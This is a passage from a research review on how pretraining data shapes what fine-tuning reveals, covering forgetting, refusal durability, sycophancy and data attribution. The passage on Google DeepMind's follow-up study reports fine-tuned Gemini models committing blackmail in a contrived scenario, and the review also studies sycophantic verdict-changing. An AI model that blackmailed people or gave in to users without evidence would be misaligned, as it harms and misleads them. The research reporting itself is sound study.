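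They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text. Then they post-trained them on a music corpus of 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, stopping when the loss on held-out music text no longer improved. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on 200 million tokens of chemistry text and measured the loss on music again:

forgetting = loss on music after chemistry training − loss on music before it

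The models differed in how much of the music corpus had also been in pretraining: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it, once. This made almost no difference to the loss on music just after post-training, so a developer who tested the models before releasing them would have considered them equally good at music. After the chemistry training, however, the models pretrained on more of the music had a lower loss on it.

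Feng and colleagues published these results as curves without exact figures. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, plots the losses for all three corpus sizes on an axis from 1.4 to 2.2. Losses on text also don't measure how much practical skill the models kept.

Because models exposed to music early also saw more music in total, Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw the music corpus exactly once, divided between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the chemistry training. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, but they also report that the final loss on music kept falling as the share in pretraining rose. Both statements can be true if "best" also takes into account the loss immediately after post-training.

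Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate usually preserves more of the old skill but teaches less of the new one, so Feng and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and compared the best trade-offs. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data. At 1 billion, it helped with music but not noticeably with FLAN, a collection of instruction data. It did help with Tulu 3, a newer and more varied instruction set.

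Feng and colleagues could not vary the pretraining of a larger model, so they looked for a related pattern in the public 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry, then tested it on 50,000 of its original SFT examples. The model forgot examples that had been familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones with the same loss after SFT. Familiar examples may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

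They also offer a mathematical model, a simple linear network that learns separate features. If pretraining includes some music, the network can develop features used only for music, and chemistry training doesn't change them. If pretraining includes no music, post-training on music must alter features shared with other subjects, and chemistry training then overwrites those changes.

However, the formal proof relies on two assumptions that contradict each other. Let α be the share of music in pretraining, β the strength of a music-only feature, and s the strength that post-training gives a competing shared feature. The first assumption is that αβ is greater than the shared feature's strength in the mixture. That strength is at least αs, so β must be greater than s. The second assumption is that s is more than twice β. Feng describes the model in the thesis as an illustration of a mechanism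 rather than a proof about real language models, and it should be treated as no more than that.

Training methods can also make a skill more durable. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and adding it to post-training reduced later forgetting at both model sizes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports 31% less forgetting when OLMo-2-1B had a short midtraining phase with a different optimiser before training on mathematics. This optimiser favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

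Earlier training can have the same kind of hidden influence when it all happens in post-training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B in several stages to answer survey questions as typical Democrats or Republicans would. They then fine-tuned the models on the opposing party's answers. Among models that favoured Republican answers after three stages, fine-tuning on Democratic answers changed 25% of their Republican answers if the first stage had also favoured Republicans, 44% if it had been neutral, and 62% if it had favoured Democrats. The groups' preferences after the three stages were only roughly equal, since each group covered a range of scores.

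### Does the text have to come last?

Lu and colleagues found that safety text had to come last, while Feng and colleagues recommend early exposure. The two findings are compatible, because "early" in Feng and colleagues' music experiments means before post-training. They compared pretraining that had music mixed in with pretraining that had none, but did not test music that appeared only at the start, followed by a long stretch of other text. Lu and colleagues tested a short version of that order with safety text, and the protection disappeared. Their models then learned to refuse from separate SFT data, whereas the music models were trained on the same corpus at both stages.

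Sam and colleagues varied when safety data entered pretraining, using 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens. They started adding explanations of harmful content and examples of refusals at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. When they started made the clearest difference after the models had gone through safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. At that stage, starting after 20% gave the safest models under ordinary sampling. Models that started earlier saw more safety data, and every model that received it kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment does not test whether safety data has to come last.

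Waiting until the end of pretraining to add safety text can have disadvantages. In a test with code, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* found that a larger share of specialised data could not make up for introducing it too late. The documents about well-behaved AI in *Alignment Pretraining* also had a more lasting effect when they appeared throughout pretraining. A developer who wants refusal to last therefore has some reason to include safety text throughout pretraining and up to the start of SFT. Lu and colleagues did not try this, so it is unknown whether it would work better than a final window alone.

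## Why a difference can stay hidden until fine-tuning

The results suggest five explanations, none of which fits all the cases so far. They lead to different predictions about when the gap should appear and what should remove it.

The simplest explanation is that one base model is already better, but the test's format hides the difference until fine-tuning teaches both models to answer in a way that shows it. If so, a better prompt or a probe should reveal the gap in the base models without changing their weights.

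Another possibility is that both base models contain the same information but store it differently, and fine-tuning can use it in only one of them. If so, a probe at the right token should tell the base models apart, and longer fine-tuning should do little to improve the weaker one.

The advantage could also come from overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. If one model was pretrained on the fine-tuning examples, or on very similar ones, fine-tuning strengthens or revives what it learned from them. The gap between the models should then be largest on that material and shrink if the fine-tuning data is unrelated to it.

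Earlier data may instead protect a skill. Both models learn the skill, but later training overwrites more of it in one than in the other. The gap appears because one model's score falls further, so training on an unrelated task should be enough to produce it.

Finally, pretraining data may determine which rule a model learns from fine-tuning examples that fit several rules equally well. Models with different pretraining data should then differ only on questions where the rules give different answers, and adding a few fine-tuning examples that fit only one of the rules should remove the difference.

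Several of these explanations can be true of the same case, because a faulty test explains why a difference went unnoticed, while the others explain where it came from.

### Matching the explanations to the cases

In the table, "supported" means that results from the case match a prediction of the explanation. "Excluded" means that the design or the results rule out the explanation as the main cause. "Possible" covers the rest, including many combinations nobody has tested.

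| Case | Faulty test | Storage | Familiar data | Protection | Choice of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised facts | Supported | Supported | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |
| Stalled benchmark scores | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Reasoning examples | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Leaked test questions | Possible | Possible | Supported | Possible | Possible |
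| Toxic text | Supported | Possible | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |
| Documents about motives | Possible | Possible | Excluded | Excluded | Supported |
| Safety text read last | Possible | Possible | Possible | Supported | Possible |

The explanation is clearest in the biography experiment. Probes showed a difference between the two base models that recitation had not. Neither model had seen any questions, so familiarity with them cannot explain the difference. The weaker model failed even with its weights frozen, so overwriting cannot be the main problem. A choice between rules may still have contributed, because a model could fit the fine-tuning questions by looking up stored facts or by memorising each answer separately.

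In the case of toxic text, an instruction in the prompt was enough to reveal the 4chan model's advantage, so the base model must already have had it. Familiarity with the fine-tuning data is an unlikely cause because that data was general and not drawn from 4chan.

For leaked questions, the main evidence for familiarity is that the advantage after SFT was confined to the leaked benchmarks. The prompts also fit this explanation. Kocyigit and Yildirim used the same wording for the SFT examples, the leaked copies and the tests. For GRPO, they used a different layout, with tags around the reasoning and a worked example, and the advantage was smaller in most models. But they changed the training method along with the layout, and they did not fine-tune on unrelated data, which would be the most direct test.

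The dispatch models had similar amounts of practice with their respective documents, yet the same ambiguous examples pushed them in opposite directions. A choice of rule explains this more easily than familiarity does. Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest crew. After fine-tuning on only ambiguous examples, the charter model kept choosing the charter's crew as the price rose. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, it chose that crew much less often at higher prices. The conflicting examples therefore made the model's choices depend on price, rather than just adding random mistakes.

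In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, training on arithmetic was enough to produce the gap in refusals, as one would expect if the safety text protected them. Familiarity is a less likely explanation, since the text with the most refusal phrases gave little protection, but it is still possible because the earlier SFT data included refusals of harmful requests, a subject the safety text had covered. The earlier text may also have determined which rule the model followed, since arithmetic examples are equally consistent with refusing harmful requests and with answering them.

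The reasoning experiment is among the least informative about the cause, because overlap with the fine-tuning data, the effect of long answers on test scores, and forgetting during SFT could each have contributed to the result. In the checkpoint comparisons in *No Second Run* and similar studies, the later checkpoint has trained on more text of every kind, so it could have an advantage for any of the five reasons.

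### How fine-tuning changes the use of existing information

Two of these explanations require that a base model can contain information it does not use in its answers. Laubrock provides detailed evidence of this and of how fine-tuning changes it.

One test used 748 pairs of true and false statements with a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock measured how well a model's preference for answering "True" separated the true statements from the false ones:

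d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, and z converts that probability to a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the ranking is at chance, and a negative value means the model tends to rank false statements higher. The maximum d′ with this many pairs is 4.54. Since d′ depends only on the ranking, a model that answers "False" to everything can still score well if it is less sure of that answer for the true statements.

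Probes reached the maximum score in all six base models, but the answers of the OLMo 2 base model scored only 0.80, and those of the base model of Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored −0.88. After SFT, the two models' answers scored 3.36 and 4.54. In a further test that may explain the low scores, Laubrock trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, the probe ranked the negated statements the wrong way round, apparently because it responded to whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not".

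To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model while both processed the same prompt. On a subset of the pairs, copying only the activations at the tokens after the statement, halfway through the network, raised OLMo 2's score from 0.63 to 3.26 and Apertus's from −0.87 to 4.15. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the models used the statement at later tokens. But in OLMo 2, copying the activations at the statement itself a few layers earlier transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had also changed how that model represented the statement.

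A small amount of fine-tuning data can determine whether a model uses such information well or badly. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 general conversations and, in some versions, about 2,000 judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a German news text. With correctly labelled judgements, the model's d′ (where 0 is chance) on separate newspaper texts was 2.18, compared with −0.06 without the judgements. On short chat messages, the same training lowered d′ from 0.04 to −0.58, although probes could still identify whether a person or an AI wrote a message about as well as before. The model had learned to rely on features that indicate AI authorship in news, but these often indicate a human author in chats.

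In the negation results, probes worked equally well on all the base models, but the models' answers scored anywhere from −0.88 to a perfect 4.54, and post-training narrowed this range. This is almost the reverse of a latent effect, which would require two base models to answer equally badly while only one represented the truth. Laubrock's results make such a case plausible but do not demonstrate it.

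### A mathematical model of balanced pretraining

In an ICML 2026 paper, Javanmard and colleagues used a simple mathematical setting to study which pretraining data makes post-training effective. They argue that balanced data creates latent abilities that post-training activates.

Each prompt in their setting contains n examples. An example consists of a list of numbers, x, and a label, y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights, w, are the same within a prompt but differ between prompts. The model has to work out w from the examples without changing its own parameters. This is called in-context learning.

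The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax step. During pretraining it estimates w in one step. In post-training it improves its estimate over k steps, which stand in for written reasoning:

new estimate = old estimate + V S (old estimate − w)

S describes how much the inputs in the prompt vary in each direction, and V is the matrix that the model learns. The first estimate is zero. The model can compute V S (old estimate − w) from the examples without being given w. Each step multiplies the error by I + VS, where I is the identity matrix, so the error disappears if V equals −S⁻¹.

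Let Σ₀ be the covariance of the pretraining inputs, meaning how much they vary in each direction and together. With long prompts, pretraining brings V close to −Σ₀⁻¹. Suppose the inputs of a new task have covariance Σ₀ + Δ. At the start of post-training, each step then multiplies the error by roughly:

I + VS ≈ −Σ₀⁻¹Δ

An example with a single direction, where Δ is 0.5, shows the effect of balance. If one model's pretraining inputs had a variance of 1 in this direction, each step multiplies its error by −0.5, and after three steps the error is an eighth of its original size. If another model's inputs had a variance of 0.1, each step multiplies its error by −5, and after three steps the error is 125 times its original size. Yet both models make almost no error on inputs like those in their own pretraining data, so a test on such inputs would not distinguish them.

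The difference also affects how easily the models can be trained. Javanmard and colleagues compare SFT, which trains the model on every intermediate estimate, with outcome supervision, which scores only the last one and stands in for reinforcement learning. Under outcome supervision, the largest safe training step is proportional to:

1 ÷ (k² × ρ²ᵏ⁻²)

Here ρ is the largest factor, in absolute value, by which a reasoning step multiplies the error. With three reasoning steps, the second model in the example would need training steps about 10,000 times smaller than the first model would. Pretraining data that varies enough in every direction keeps ρ small for a wide range of new tasks.

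This account clearly explains how pretraining can prepare a model for later training, but it only partly explains latent effects, because testing the base models on the new task would reveal the difference. In the example, one model's error after a single step on that task is already ten times the other's before any post-training. A developer would miss this only by testing on the old kind of input. In the terms used above, that is a faulty test, because it covers the wrong task.

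The argument is also weaker for SFT. In the solution Javanmard and colleagues derive, SFT replaces V in the directions covered by its data and keeps the pretrained values elsewhere, so good SFT data can make up for much of what pretraining lacked. Javanmard and colleagues cite the NVIDIA reasoning experiment as an example of latent abilities, but the effect in that experiment appeared after SFT, where pretraining balance matters less in their theory.

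They also did not test the claim about balance directly. They derived it from their formulas, and in their experiments they varied the amount of post-training data and the number of reasoning steps but kept the pretraining distribution fixed. The larger of their two kinds of model has 9.5 million parameters and was trained on the same regression task, not on text. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs and unlimited pretraining prompts, and it simplifies reinforcement learning to fitting a known final answer, with no sampling. It shows that a latent advantage can arise in a simple system, but it does not estimate how large that advantage would be in a language model.

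### Traits that fine-tuning creates

A trait that appears only after fine-tuning may come from the fine-tuning data. This cannot fully explain a difference between two models that received identical fine-tuning, since both should acquire the trait. But it is a serious alternative explanation when researchers compare released models, or follow a single model through training, and attribute what they find to pretraining.

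*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) traces one such trait, sycophancy, through 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. Sycophancy is the tendency to give in to a user who offers no new evidence. In each trial, the model read a short account of something a person had done, followed by a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" that the researchers had written as if it were the model's own. A user then disagreed, and the model gave a second verdict. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model abandoned the first verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

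Most of the average sycophancy was present before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, disagreement raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage and by 59 points after 2,000 steps of midtraining on data that included instructions. Across 29 of the models, post-training typically raised or lowered the average by 11 points.

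However, the base models were usually of little use for predicting which questions a released model gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern from the released model's earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how those checkpoints answered without pressure. A score of 1 means that a checkpoint's own pattern of giving in removes all the remaining prediction error, and 0 means that it removes none. The base models had a median score of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.31. In a closer study of six released models, the checkpoint after DPO scored between 0.85 and 0.98, while the best model trained from the same base by a different route scored no more than 0.44.

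Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model are both built on Llama 3.1 8B but were fine-tuned differently, and they responded very differently to disagreement about an account of a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict, the probability of a changed verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

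The result depends on the kind of post-training. For five OLMo 3 models that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT, the base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94. The base models' activations also contained some information that their answers did not show. For several released models that had been through SFT, adding these activations improved the prediction by 0.07 to 0.18. Part of this improvement may come from features common to many models, because activations from unrelated models also helped slightly.

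These results are strong evidence against assuming that a released model inherits its particular weaknesses from its base. Pretraining text could still influence those weaknesses. If it affects which rule a model learns from ambiguous examples during post-training, the base model's behaviour might predict little about the released model's. Testing this would require applying the same post-training to base models with different pretraining data. Huang and Cai used public checkpoints, which often differed in data, training method and amount of training all at once.

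Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* that versions of two Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closely matched the released versions on safety tests. The team attributed this result to pretraining and SFT together, and did not extend the claim to other model families. It later came closer to separating the two influences by changing who wrote the fine-tuning answers.

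The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), examined three traits: doubting that the year is 2026, committing blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when repeatedly told that an answer is wrong. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the OLMo 3 training data. The prompts stayed the same, but the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of two other models, or the original OLMo data.

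Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini had written the answers but not when the answers came from the OLMo data. In general, the more often the model that wrote the answers showed one of these traits, the more often the fine-tuned model did. However, the fine-tuned models blackmailed more often than the models that wrote the answers and doubted the date less often.

The team traced the date confusion to the roughly 7% of prompts whose answers mentioned a date, and the blackmail to the roughly 5% whose answers involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to each group with those from the OLMo data removed the corresponding trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The remaining Gemini answers were apparently enough to pass on the trait unless other examples demonstrated different behaviour. A developer who deletes the obvious examples and still sees the trait might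 therefore wrongly conclude that it came from pretraining.

Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed but depended little on which model had written the answers. Gemini 3 Flash also showed more distress after fine-tuning on the OLMo examples than the OLMo model did after its own SFT, so the pretrained model seems to matter. One of the seven hypotheses Google DeepMind considered is that the examples don't settle what the right behaviour is, and the model then falls back on what it learned in pretraining, much as the dispatch models did. Comparing Gemini with OLMo cannot establish this, because the two base models differ in far more than their pretraining text, and the OLMo model trained on its full SFT dataset while Gemini trained on a sample of 10,000 prompts.

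## How to measure the effect of pretraining data

Fine-tuning a model pretrained on each candidate corpus takes more compute than testing only the base models. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on how often fine-tuning changes which corpus looks best. The best evidence on this is in *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026), and much of it favours testing the base models.

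Fan and colleagues, mostly at Google, pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures. Each mixture combined one of three web corpora with code and reference text, and the web text made up 65%, 45% or 25% of the total. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to every model, using the same instruction data. They tested the models on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after SFT, comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers both times, so a change of test can't explain their results.

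For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before SFT and the nine scores after it. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Correlation at 240 million parameters | Correlation at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing everyday scenes) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.77 | 0.80 |
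| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

A correlation r can be converted into the chance that two randomly chosen mixtures keep their order, assuming that the scores are roughly normally distributed:

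chance of keeping the same order = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

For HellaSwag, the chance is about 95%. At the 1-billion average of 0.59, it is about 70%, so a developer who chose between two mixtures by base score would choose the wrong one about three times in ten. Many of those mistakes would make little difference, because mixtures with similar scores are the most likely to swap ranks.

Fan and colleagues conclude that base scores become more reliable as models grow. The average correlation rose, but the correlation went up on 11 benchmarks and down on eight. Without MNLI, WinoGrande, SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, the average would have fallen. The correlations are also imprecise because each is calculated from nine mixtures. A correlation of 0.59 on a single benchmark has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.9.

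Noise can produce a low correlation even when SFT hasn't reordered the mixtures. WiC has 638 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. If the mixtures differ by less than that, the correlation will be weak even if SFT changes nothing, and WiC will be a poor way to compare the mixtures both before and after SFT.

The choice of benchmarks favours base tests in another way. Fan and colleagues did not test code, long documents, safety or competition mathematics, and most of the latent effects described so far appeared in areas like these. A near-perfect correlation on HellaSwag is useful to a developer who cares about that benchmark, but mixtures that improved one common-sense benchmark often made others worse.

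Testing pretraining data on models of the wrong size could mislead a developer as much as testing it at the wrong training stage. Replacing a lightly filtered web corpus with one filtered for educational content raised scores on sentence-inference tests such as MNLI by 5.0 points in the 240-million-parameter models but lowered them by 4.4 points in the 1-billion-parameter models. This difference between the sizes shrank after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but did not disappear, so a developer who fine-tuned the smaller models before testing them would still have misjudged the corpus's effect on the larger ones.

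*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also supports base tests. It reports that among same-size models trained on game puzzles, those that were stronger after pretraining were consistently stronger after SFT. However, it compares models with different amounts of pretraining compute, which is easier than comparing two corpora of the same length.

### Testing whether a base model can recognise a good answer

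A better test of base models might remove the need to fine-tune every candidate. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) proposes one called RuDE. Base models are bad at writing full answers to open-ended requests, so RuDE measures whether they can tell a good answer from a slightly worse one.

The requests come from four existing benchmarks, covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. Each request has a list of criteria for a good answer. To build a pair of answers:

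1. Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, and GPT-4.1 checks it against every criterion. Gemini revises the answer until it meets them all.
2. Gemini writes a second answer of about the same length that breaks between one and five chosen criteria and meets the rest. GPT-4.1 checks this too, and Gemini revises until the answer has exactly the intended faults.

In one request, a doctor asks about new guidelines for cardiac arrest. A good answer explains that vasopressin should not replace epinephrine, while a degraded version could recommend the replacement but get everything else right. People who reviewed 100 of the 28,683 samples agreed with the labels in 92% of cases.

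The score is the share of pairs in which the base model prefers the good answer:

score = share of pairs where log P(good answer | request) > log P(degraded answer | request)

The method of degrading the answers affects the scores. When the researchers took the best and worst of 32 ordinary answers by GPT-5, even GPT-5 identified the better one only 27.1% of the time. When they had a model rewrite one passage of a good answer, the edit was so easy to spot that base models with 30 and 235 billion parameters scored almost the same (79.2% and 80.6%).

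Li and colleagues used RuDE to score 16 base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. These scores had correlations above 0.9 with the original benchmark scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions, while scores on MMLU and similar tests predicted the medical results poorly. The researchers also trained three of the base models with reinforcement learning on the medical requests. As RuDE had predicted, Qwen3-4B then scored higher than the larger Qwen2.5-7B and lower than Qwen2.5-14B, though a random ordering of three models would be right one time in six.

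These correlations do not show that RuDE can detect a latent effect. The models differ greatly in size and quality, and ordinary base scores can also rank very different models correctly, as they did for the six base models that Cai and colleagues compared. Choosing between corpora requires ranking models of the same size that differ only in their data. A direct test would be to run RuDE on the two NVIDIA models whose averages differed only after SFT.

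RuDE scores may also depend on the answer format. The prompt labels the two answers A and B and includes two solved examples. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% on the easiest pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it sometimes failed to make a readable choice. A low score could therefore mean that a model can't handle lettered options, which a little fine-tuning would fix.

### Tracing an answer back to the training documents

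Training-data attribution starts from a finished model instead of a choice between corpora. Researchers take one of the model's answers and estimate how much each training document contributed to it. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which is impossible with a billion documents. Influence functions approximate the result:

influence of document z on answer q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

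Here g is the gradient, a list of how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss on a text. If the gradients of the document and the answer point in similar directions, a training step on the document also makes the answer more probable. H describes how quickly the gradients change as the weights change, and H⁻¹ corrects for this. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

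Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these approximations by retraining. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, and trained a second small model on the rest. When only the model trained on all the data had learned the construction or fact, they knew the removed sentences were responsible. They then counted how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential were among those removed.

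The results depended heavily on the subject. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten were removed sentences. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found such sentences every time. For facts, the best method reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences were related to the question, and a document can influence a model without containing what the model learned. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn about reflexives.

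The researchers used one random seed and did no fine-tuning. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, 2026) instead applied attribution to a fine-tuned model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They sampled 5.7 million of its 1.26 billion pretraining documents, sorted them into 576 combinations of topic and format, and averaged the influence scores within each group because scores for single documents are unreliable.

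Documentation had the strongest positive influence on questions about science and on factual questions about the social sciences. For SocialIQA, the test of social situations, the most helpful formats were customer support, frequently asked questions and question-and-answer forums. The most influential group for SocialIQA combined literature with customer support. It contains only about 34,000 documents, and apparently consists largely of short exchanges about book clubs.

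To check whether these documents mattered, Matlin and colleagues trained the base model to forget the most influential ones in each topic, and compared this with forgetting random documents from the same topic. Forgetting the influential documents lowered SocialIQA scores clearly more. The difference was weak for MMLU's science questions and absent for its social-science questions, and on ARC-Challenge forgetting random documents lowered scores slightly more. Ai2, which develops OLMo, cautions in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that the results don't amount to a recipe such as adding more literature.

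### What attribution on the base model misses

An influence score calculated entirely on a base model measures how a document affected that model's answers, but not how fine-tuning will change them. Matlin and colleagues partly avoided this limitation by taking the documents' gradients from the base model and the benchmark questions' gradients from the fine-tuned one.

The combination requires an assumption about the training in between. A full calculation would multiply by a further matrix, J, which describes how a small change in the base weights alters the weights after fine-tuning:

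influence after fine-tuning = g₁(q)ᵀ J H⁻¹ g₀(z)

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the base and fine-tuned models. Matlin and colleagues treated the contribution of fine-tuning as the identity matrix, which in effect assumes that fine-tuning leaves any small change in the base weights intact. The method can still find documents that became useful because the fine-tuned model answers differently, but not documents that make fine-tuning itself work better or do less damage, as the safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiment seems to have done.

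The forgetting test has the same gap, because Matlin and colleagues made the base model forget documents and then tested it without fine-tuning it first. Fine-tuning the altered models before testing them would show whether the forgotten documents still mattered after fine-tuning. SFT data could replace some of them, and others could matter more than they did in the base model.

Attribution to pretraining documents will also miss causes that lie in the post-training data. Gemini models, for example, picked up some traits from SFT answers. In Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, a harmful behaviour emerged in the OLMo 2 family during DPO, so the researchers ranked the preference data by influence and repeated DPO with the top examples removed or their labels swapped. However, Rosser and Lee found in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that removing the SFT examples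 that display a trait often has little effect on that trait.

Attribution is therefore more useful for suggesting which documents to vary in an experiment than for measuring their effect. Trying more than one method is also wise, since *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete view of the data's influence.

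### Has better data mattered more than better models?

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), an article on how language models improved between 2019 and 2025, draws its main conclusion from base scores. Patel and Han took a public corpus and a public model recipe (the architecture, optimiser, learning rate schedule and similar choices) from each year. They trained small models with combinations of these corpora and recipes, repeated runs with several seeds, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

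At the largest computing budget, replacing the oldest corpus with the newest reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. That budget was 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, enough to train a model with roughly 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens.

Crossing the corpora with the recipes was a good choice, because it can show whether a corpus works only with a particular recipe. The effect of a corpus mostly didn't depend on the recipe, since adding an effect for the corpus to an effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in scores. Patel and Han also warn that better data might matter less in larger models, and that the main value of new recipes may have been to make much larger training runs possible.

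All the scores come from models that had only been pretrained. UltraFineWeb, one of the 2025 corpora, was filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model's performance. If its developers measured performance on similar base benchmarks, they selected the text partly for what Patel and Han later measured. Benchmark questions have also had more time to spread across the web and into the newer corpora.

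Patel and Han could test this by giving every model in the grid the same SFT, rerunning the ten benchmarks and recalculating both factors. If the factor for data fell well below 12, a short SFT can provide part of the advantage that models got from newer corpora, such as familiarity with questions and answers. If it rose, the newer corpora had prepared the models to learn more from SFT. The factor for recipes could change too, because the optimiser and the learning rate affect how a model responds to further training. A corpus and a recipe that seemed independent before SFT might also interact after it.

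### Designing an experiment

Suppose a developer wants to know whether to add worked chemistry problems to a corpus. A convincing experiment could pretrain models with 0%, 1% and 5% of the problems, each time replacing an equal amount of other text. The replaced text should also be about chemistry, or the result could come from the subject rather than the worked solutions. Testing several amounts makes a chance result easier to recognise, because a real effect should usually change in an orderly way with the amount of data. It need not keep rising, as the experiment with 4chan posts showed.

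Each amount of the data being tested needs several pretraining runs with different random seeds. Many studies repeat only the fine-tuning, which takes less compute but doesn't measure how much results vary between pretraining runs on the same text.

The developer should then fine-tune every model with at least two recipes, for example one SFT set of short answers and another of long solutions. In the NVIDIA experiment, the advantage from reasoning data depended heavily on the SFT dataset, so one recipe is not enough to show how general an effect is. No fine-tuning examples should appear in any pretraining corpus. If the developer plans to reuse examples at both stages in the final model, they should test that as a separate condition.

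The developer has to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning and score them the same way. Harder tasks added after fine-tuning don't count towards the change in the gap. The developer should then train every fine-tuned model for one further stage on something unrelated and repeat the tests, because otherwise they would miss effects like the protection of refusals.

### How large is the error?

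The change in the gap, L, combines four scores, and each one adds its own error. If each score has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the standard error of L is:

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 points

On the four benchmarks that the NVIDIA team used at both stages, L was 3.93. If each of the four averages behind it had a standard error of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.9 points either side of the estimate, from almost exactly 0 to 7.9. The real standard errors are unknown.

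For a score near 50%, it takes 2,500 questions to reach a standard error of 1 point, even before counting any variation between training runs. More runs reduce the error slowly. If the error from a single run is 1 point, the standard error of L is 2 points with one run per corpus, 1 point with four, and half a point with 16.

The errors are often not independent, which usually helps. A base model that was lucky in pretraining will probably still be a little better after fine-tuning, and this luck cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from the other. If a model's two errors have a correlation of ρ, and the errors of models A and B are unrelated, the standard error of L becomes:

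2 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.75, it is 1 point instead of 2. All four scores also come from the same questions, so the developer should calculate L for each question and measure how much L varies across questions, instead of combining four separate margins of error.

A latent effect also requires the gap before fine-tuning to be near zero. If each base model's score has a standard error of 1 point, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of almost 3 points in either direction. The developer should decide in advance how small a gap to treat as negligible, such as 1 point, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If each run has the same 1-point standard error, this would take at least eight runs per corpus.

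Searching through many benchmarks for a latent effect makes false alarms likely. If the data has no effect on 20 benchmarks, on average one will still show a statistically significant change in the gap at the 5% level by chance. A result is especially suspect if the benchmark was picked because its gap was tiny before fine-tuning and large afterwards. The developer should therefore choose the main test beforehand or confirm the result with new training runs.

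### What it would cost

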